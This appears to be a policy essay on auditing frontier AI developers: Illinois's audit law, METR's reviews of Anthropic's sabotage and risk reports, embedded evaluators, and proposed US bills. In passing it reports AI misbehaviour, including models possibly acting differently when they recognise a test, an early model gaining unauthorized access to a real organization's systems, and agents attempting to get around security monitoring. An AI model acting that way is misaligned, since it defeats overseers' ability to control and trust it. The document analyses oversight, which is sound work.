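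In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted Illinois to first study third-party audits, as Virginia is doing. It asked whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would ensure consistency and whether auditors need a license. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also argued that there are too few auditors and no agreed standards.

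These objections combine several problems. The claim that the act has no standards for what to assess is mostly wrong, because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with section 10 and with the framework. In the late-test example, the auditor needs little more than two dates. The criteria become unclear only when the framework is vague, and the developer can fix that itself.

The claim about methodology is more accurate. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, and no equivalent exists specifically for frontier AI. General standards such as ISAE 3000 cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the result, but not, for instance, how many of a developer's safety tests to sample or how to check a monitoring system that changes every week. Two firms could follow the same standard and do quite different audits. The NYU center suggests that the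 state's emergency management agency could help by issuing nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the act as requiring "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to gather evidence and write an opinion, but most have little experience with tests for biological weapons or loss of control. Research groups that test models have the technical experience, but most have little experience with auditing. The act's competence rule lets an audit firm bring in technical experts as contractors. It is less clear how a firm can have "demonstrated competence" in a kind of audit that no US law has required before. A sensible reading would accept related work, such as audits of online platforms, security audits or evaluations of frontier models.

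Supporters reply, as a California committee did in 2025, that the law will create the auditing profession. The NYU center expects the law to speed up the development of auditors and standards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in May that the field had about a year and a half to prepare. Passing the law first and leaving time to prepare is a better plan than waiting for auditors to appear, and a study like Virginia's could have run during that time.

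The market also doesn't need to be large. Perhaps a dozen companies will meet the revenue and computing thresholds, so a few competent firms could do all the audits. But a specialist firm with so few clients might not want to risk losing one by classifying a deviation as material.

Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI startups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that the audit was an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates. Kudon also argued that startups could fall under the law by adapting someone else's large model, and that $500 million will seem like less money as the industry grows. Adapting a model might bring a startup under the basic transparency duties but not the audit, and the industry's growth is a reason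 to revisit the threshold later.

The first auditors won't have to start from nothing, because some AI companies have already let outsiders review their risk reports.

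## Outside reviews of AI companies' own risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published its own assessment of whether its Claude models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. No law required either document. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized some of the reasoning, and one of its questions led Anthropic to find a mistake in its own answers. METR has since published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews have been good at catching errors and weak arguments, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic has largely decided what METR can see and publish.

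### Anthropic's conclusion and METR's access

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a practice exercise. Anthropic's safety policy required a written case of this kind once its models passed a certain level of capability, and the company wanted to find the problems early (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

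Anthropic's assessment relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also examined nine specific ways sabotage could happen, such as a model tampering with the training data of its successors, and judged that each added little risk.

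METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of raw data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of its danger thresholds. It could also ask staff questions.

METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on. These included that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the abilities under review, and that it knew of no special reason to distrust the test results. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why. METR then got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial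 inconsistencies.

The checklist is a good idea because it replaces vague trust with specific statements from Anthropic to METR. If one of them turns out to be false, everyone involved will know what Anthropic said, although the public can read only the questions.

### The answer Anthropic had to correct

One item concerned the written reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic's staff and software check for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is better evidence if training hasn't pushed the model to make it look innocent.

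Anthropic first indicated that there had been only negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafting and the two reviews also supported changes to how the company trains its models, meant to keep the models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

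Anthropic seems to have given an answer it hadn't fully checked, and then checked it because an outsider wanted the details. There is no sign that it was trying to mislead anyone. A company's own assessment probably contains many statements that haven't been fully checked, and most of them are never rechecked.

### Redactions and disagreements

The public version left out details of how Anthropic filters its data, trains its models and conducts some of its research, and of how its models differ from one generation to the next. Someone who sees only a redacted document can't tell whether the missing text is a trade secret or an embarrassing result. METR, which had read both versions, confirmed that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that they matched the stated reasons of preventing misuse and protecting commercial information. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic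 also disclosed a little more about how Opus 4 compared with neighboring models. Illinois officials will have no such independent check on the redactions when they receive an audit report that the developer has redacted.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with its judgment on all nine routes to sabotage. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims, and it listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The significant issues were:

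- Anthropic put too much weight on the lack of warning signs in the model's written reasoning.
- It was too confident that the model hadn't behaved better because it recognized a test.
- It hadn't explained how it decided how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be.

None of these gaps changed METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Models will become more capable, so the same gaps would matter more in a later report.

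An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. Anthropic fixed many of these before publication, and more than half were gone from the final review, which also included some new issues METR had added. The fixes improved the report, but readers saw a tidier document than the one Anthropic had first considered good enough.

METR also disclosed what it couldn't check. For example, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models. Those estimates helped support the claim that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

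### The reviews of early 2026

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the report on February 11, 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on March 3. The revision let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. This time METR (2026) published a review of each version and recommended that people read the first. Other reviewers should do the same, so that companies can correct their reports without hiding the original mistakes.

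In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more critical of the evidence than in its 2025 review, though, and was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

One dispute was about a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In a separate document, Anthropic disclosed that three of the 16 had originally thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. The final figure of zero is accurate but misleading on its own.

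METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of the model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems in January. This happened during a cybersecurity test that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet, not in public use, but a reviewer would still have wanted to know about it.

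As with the checklist, Anthropic noticed its own mistake because it had to show its work to an outsider. It discovered this incident in August while preparing material for METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 test records had found three similar incidents but missed a set of records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

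In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered whether Opus 4.6 or weaker models could automate research in any field. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

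Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but for reasons it hadn't given. An auditor who reported only whether the conclusion was correct would have missed the weakness in Anthropic's method, and the same method might give a wrong answer for the next model. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already arrived, and METR (2026) noted in an updated version of the review that neither the report nor the review applied to it.

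### The August report and two very different reviews

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse.

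METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing.

METR saw extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold is supposed to make a company act, so a developer has an interest in deciding that it hasn't crossed one. An auditor in Illinois would also have to judge whether a threshold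 had been crossed if the developer's framework required extra safeguards above it.

The public can't easily judge who is right. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what kind of evidence was missing.

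The lightweight review could be published in full because it contained few secrets. When a reviewer sees more confidential material, its conclusions are better supported but harder for others to check, so readers have to rely more on the reviewer's competence and independence.

### How much confidence the reviews can give

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The levels describe how much an audit can establish, depending on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

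At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can report on that system's properties, assuming the company has been honest. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organization, including models that only staff use. Levels 3 and 4 rely on even fewer assumptions and cover all relevant systems, processes and risks. A level 4 audit would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

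Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible.

The paper calls level 1 the peak of current practice, so METR's 2025 review can't rank any higher. That ranking makes sense because METR examined one report about a few models, took Anthropic's word for important facts and interviewed only one employee. If Anthropic had tried to deceive METR, METR would probably not have found out. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so this isn't criticism from a rival.

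The November 2026 work involved much deeper access and looks closer to level 2, but it covered one type of risk rather than the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. That would have been useful for the May review, which a newer model had already made outdated by the time the review was published.

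METR's reviews also lack the fixed criteria of an audit, because nobody has defined "very low" risk. But METR can criticize a weak argument even if the company has kept all its promises, while an Illinois auditor has little basis for doing so.

### Anthropic's policy compared with OpenAI's

Under Anthropic's policy, evaluations happen internally and "by external parties as appropriate". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, but an optional review is easy to skip when a report is awkward.

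On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has tested models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

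OpenAI's written commitment to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" is about as loose as Anthropic's. In practice, OpenAI has mostly invited outsiders to examine particular models, methods and systems. METR lists a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for an open model, and a three-week test of the software that monitors its internal AI agents. The list includes no review of a company-wide OpenAI risk report like the ones Anthropic writes. Outsiders learn useful facts about OpenAI's models this way, but they don't get to examine the company's whole argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

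Outside reviewers can compare companies without waiting for each to write a similar report if they assess the risks themselves. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the terms of the international assurance standard, this resembles a direct engagement, whereas the reviews of Anthropic's reports are closer to attestation. A direct assessment lets the outsider choose the questions, so a company can't avoid a subject by leaving it out of its report. But it takes more work and still requires every company to agree.

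### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not others followed. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

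Two pilots had already taken place. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider reading a risk report would almost certainly have missed it, since the company can't disclose a flaw it doesn't know about.

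The second pilot followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They asked how the company had compiled the data they were analyzing, and requested more complete records because the first set was limited. But they couldn't run the model involved or directly inspect data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

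Charnock and colleagues want something more permanent. They recommend that evaluators:

- work continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work
- examine at least how the company monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended
- publish a detailed report at least every three months
- take serious unresolved problems to the board, and eventually to the government if the company doesn't act.

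The company would also have to say publicly which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. This resembles the audit implementation reports that online platforms must publish in the EU. It would also fill a gap in Illinois, where a developer doesn't have to respond to its auditor.

### How internal audit compares

A company can also get a second opinion from its own staff. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 sabotage report in parallel with METR. Like METR, it endorsed the conclusion but raised doubts about some of the evidence. In December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues proposed that frontier companies have internal audit. To fill that role, the team would need to report to the board and regularly check whether the company follows its own rules, as well as criticize particular documents.

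| | Outside review of a report | Embedded evaluators | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The report, selected documents and answers to questions | Systems, staff and records, much as an employee has | Everything, in principle |
| **Independence** | Outsiders, though the company may control publication | Outsiders who work alongside the people they assess | Employees who report to the board |
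| **Speed** | Four to ten weeks for METR's two sabotage reviews | Fast once the team is in place | Fast, because the staff are already there |
| **Security** | Secret documents leave the company | The company controls the building and devices, but outsiders see more | Secrets stay with employees |

The speed of an outside review matters. METR's two sabotage reviews both came out after the models were in public use, too late for anyone to use them to delay a launch. The November review covered models from nearly four months earlier. Embedded evaluators and internal auditors could raise a problem before release, although they might not have the power to stop the release.

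Internal audit looks best on every criterion except independence, so it would work well as a supplement to outside review. Internal auditors could check routine matters all year, such as whether staff investigate the alarms a monitoring system raises, and outside evaluators could test a sample of their work. The outside evaluators would then have more time for questions on which employees are most likely to be lenient with their employer, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold.

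### Does deeper access endanger secrets?

Frontier developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator might learn how a company trains its models, which competitors would want to know, or how to get around its safeguards. Evaluators who work on site also overhear information unrelated to their assignment.

Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. To limit the damage from a leak, METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

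Security risk is partly a reason to embed evaluators in the company's office. Testing a company's internal systems remotely means sending passwords and sensitive data over the internet to an organization whose security may be worse than the company's own. An embedded evaluator can use a company laptop, work in a locked room and leave without taking any files. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. An evaluator under a similar rule could be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

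So the danger of theft looks manageable. Deciding how much the evaluators can publish is harder, as the heavy redactions in November showed. A partial solution would be for a second group of outsiders, perhaps government experts, to read the full version and say whether the public version represents it fairly. METR did this for Anthropic's report in 2025, but nobody outside the company has done it for METR's own redacted report.

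Companies also fear lawsuits. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing wouldn't be worth much. They admit that this is unfair while assessments are voluntary, since a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. That unfairness is one of the better arguments for making outside assessment compulsory.

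### Who sets the terms

The most serious objection to voluntary review is that the company decides how the review works. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews in March and October 2026 but didn't use it, and METR reports that it didn't change either review's conclusions to satisfy the company. Even an unused veto matters, because a reviewer who wants to publish and be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that it was working on the March review, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

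The terms have improved since then, though not consistently. Anthropic's October policy limits redactions to narrow categories, but the company could redact any non-public information from METR's two November publications.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it and can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR also acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for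 its research.

The concern about closeness is fair, but METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured reviewer. METR said that Anthropic's February report failed to support its own conclusion and that the company's models may have crossed a threshold. It has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both sabotage reviews and both reviews on automated research. The risks may have been low, or METR may have been too lenient, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing more of the evidence. A second reviewer with the same access and no ties to METR would help. Few people understand frontier models, so some social overlap is hard to avoid, but a company can still use several organizations.

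Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Anthropic chose METR, wrote the policy and could end the arrangement at short notice, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they find something unwelcome. The external evaluations in the EU's code of practice don't solve this problem, because the developer normally picks the evaluator there too. Some bills in the US Congress would place evaluators inside AI companies by law.

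## Proposals on who licenses, chooses and pays the auditor

Most new US proposals for checking frontier developers involve outsiders, but they differ on whether those outsiders should be private firms or government staff, and on whether developers should choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license private verifiers but let each developer hire one. California's ASSURE Act, also not yet law, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the companies.

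| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | In House committees since July; revised version announced in November | A licensed private firm that the developer hires | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill (Congress) | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it | A registered evaluator that the developer may pay | The federal government, if a catastrophe is imminent |
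| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Outline published in November | Government evaluators inside the company | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | A new federal regulator | The federal government, which must approve each release |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Introduced December 7 | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

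LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The next Congress begins on January 3 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Any federal bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. The updated version wouldn't override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The July version would have, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the override was aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore have replaced the Illinois audit before the first one took place.

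### What happened to California's SB 813

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, including SB 813, on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, says that SB 813 "failed this session", but the essay seems to predate the signing.

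It also describes a much stronger bill, under which a developer could have earned protection from lawsuits over harm by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. Under the law Newsom signed, the state's Government Operations Agency is to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Transparency Coalition. Neither account of the signed law mentions protection from lawsuits, so the most controversial part of SB 813 was probably dropped before the bill passed.

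The other law, AB 1405, sets up a California registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. A firm in San Francisco that audits a developer for Illinois would probably have to register. As described, neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

Two other states are preparing for IVOs. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five under a pilot that became law this spring, according to AI Frontiers. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

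### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size and would require large ones to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frontier AI frameworks. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, over the past three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois act, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems.

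A developer counts as "very large" if it has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would have to hire an IVO as well as undergo the compliance audit. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and actual practices are good enough to control catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only staff use. Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO could object if the developer set a danger threshold too high.

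A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering their methods, metrics and staff qualifications. An IVO would lose its license if it seriously departed from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, it could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but had been ignored.

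The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. This sensibly answers the complaint that Illinois requires auditors who don't exist, but the duty would never start if no applicant qualified.

### The bill's definition of safe enough

The bill sets the standard that the IVO would apply. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

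Suppose a developer expects a new model to produce $300 billion in benefits, and there is a 2% chance that it causes a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 7%, the expected loss is $350 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a risk well enough to tell 2% from 7%. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

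The test also allows a very dangerous model if it is useful enough. Most of the benefits might go to the company and its customers, while everyone shares the risk. A limit on the probability of disaster would be better, though that probability would be just as hard to measure. The bill calls for minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and the Under Secretary could help by setting specific ones.

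### Who would read the IVO's report

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The developer would then send the government a summary of the findings that includes the IVO's opinion. It would also publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials could read the full version and challenge excessive redactions.

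This is much better than the arrangement in Illinois, where the developer gets the report first and redacts the officials' copy. The bill is less clear about its own compliance audit. One clause gives officials only the redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

If an IVO decided that new information invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to report this. Brundage and colleagues have asked for something similar. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another IVO gets the same result.

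Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill would make companies and IVOs keep the material behind each report for five years, but that only preserves records that somebody made. An IVO would have trouble reconstructing why a company approved a release if nobody wrote down the reasons.

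OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed the third-party audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not backed a federal requirement of this kind before.

### From a bad report to a stopped model

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which the IVO couldn't do itself. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating the order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

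The bill does less about risks that are serious but not imminent. Suppose an IVO reports that a company's monitoring would miss half of its AI agents' attempts to get around security, and the company replies that it will look into this next year. The IVO would tell the government that the response is inadequate. But rejecting an IVO's advice isn't on the bill's list of violations, which covers failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap with rules on when a correction is mandatory.

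Anthropic's draft would give the government a similar emergency power but limit it more tightly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that met the same casualty or damage thresholds as SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

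Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

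### Why anyone wants private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and developers pay those regulators to oversee them. The writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. The argument for using private regulators instead of government inspectors is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. AI Frontiers summarizes this argument and then criticizes it.

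In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". These verifiers could try different methods, and the government could drop those whose work proved unreliable. A private firm can also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change its tests in a week, without a public consultation.

The argument about flexibility is good. The argument about real-world outcomes is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful IVO's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless one's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful IVO has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 90% chance. Neither the government nor the market could reliably tell them apart by waiting.

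Regulators would have to judge IVOs by their work instead. They could repeat some of the tests, check whether an IVO had missed smaller incidents, and compare how two IVOs assess the same company. This takes technical staff, so licensing private firms reduces the government's need for expertise but doesn't remove it.

Licensing would be difficult for the same reason. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. People also disagree about which risks matter most. Yet the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary license an IVO only after finding that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety. If the Under Secretary applied that standard strictly, an honest applicant might never pass. In practice, the Under Secretary would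 probably accept the best available plan, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the license as proof that the methods work.

### What goes wrong when the developer chooses and pays

AI Frontiers' main objection is that under these proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Few developers would be large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO might have only two clients and could lose half its revenue if either left.

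To address this problem, the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. But the industry would still pay the fees of licensed IVOs, even though they must be independent of it to get a license.

The threat of losing its license discourages an IVO from being lenient, since it can't have clients without one. But the government has to notice the leniency before it can act, whereas a client can readily drop a strict IVO at the next renewal.

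Some evaluators avoid depending on AI developers by having other income. A member of the research group Redwood Research writes in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Philanthropy can keep a small research group independent, but it probably can't pay for permanent checks on every large developer.

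### Five ways to reduce the conflict

**The regulator could assign the auditor.** Developers then couldn't shop for a lenient one. But an official could send a friendly auditor to a political ally and a hostile one to a critic. A lottery among licensed firms with no conflict of interest would avoid this.

Under a **pooled fee system**, every developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and the regulator would pay the auditors from it. Pooling matters even if the regulator assigns the auditor, because a company that pays the auditor directly can still dispute the hours and delay payment. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, and the FRONTIER Act would charge them for registration. Collecting a little more for audits wouldn't require much new administration.

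A **single fixed term** of about three years, which the company couldn't cut short or renew, would work better than the EU's rule that platforms change auditors after ten years. That rule didn't stop X from replacing its auditor after one bad report. Under a fixed term, the auditor couldn't win a renewal by pleasing the company or lose the job by annoying it. But each new auditor would have to spend months learning how the company works, and with only two or three qualified firms, the company would soon have to rehire a former auditor.

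**One proposal is to license auditors.** Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and lets the government revoke an auditor's license, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that checks on AI systems were fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported the argument that turning the work into a profession could help.

**One proposal is to make auditors liable for their mistakes.** The FRONTIER Act would instead make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly approved a model would owe nothing if the model then caused $2 billion of damage to hospital computers without hurting anyone.

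Some protection is reasonable because an IVO might earn $20 million a year from a client whose model could cause billions of dollars in damage, and no sensible firm would take that job with unlimited liability. But Congress could cap a negligent IVO's liability, for example at five years of its fees from that client, instead of abolishing it. Liability of that size would encourage care, and an IVO could insure against it.

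Assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from pooled fees address the conflict of interest most directly, and each measure is weaker without the other. Congress could add both to the FRONTIER Act without changing its rules on licenses, access rights and reports. IVOs would still compete to get and keep licenses, but they would no longer compete for the approval of the companies they check.

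### California's plan for evaluators inside the companies

Of the proposals, the ASSURE Act (AB 1) goes furthest in taking the choice of auditor away from developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in the California Assembly on December 7, and State Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors. It would amend SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law.

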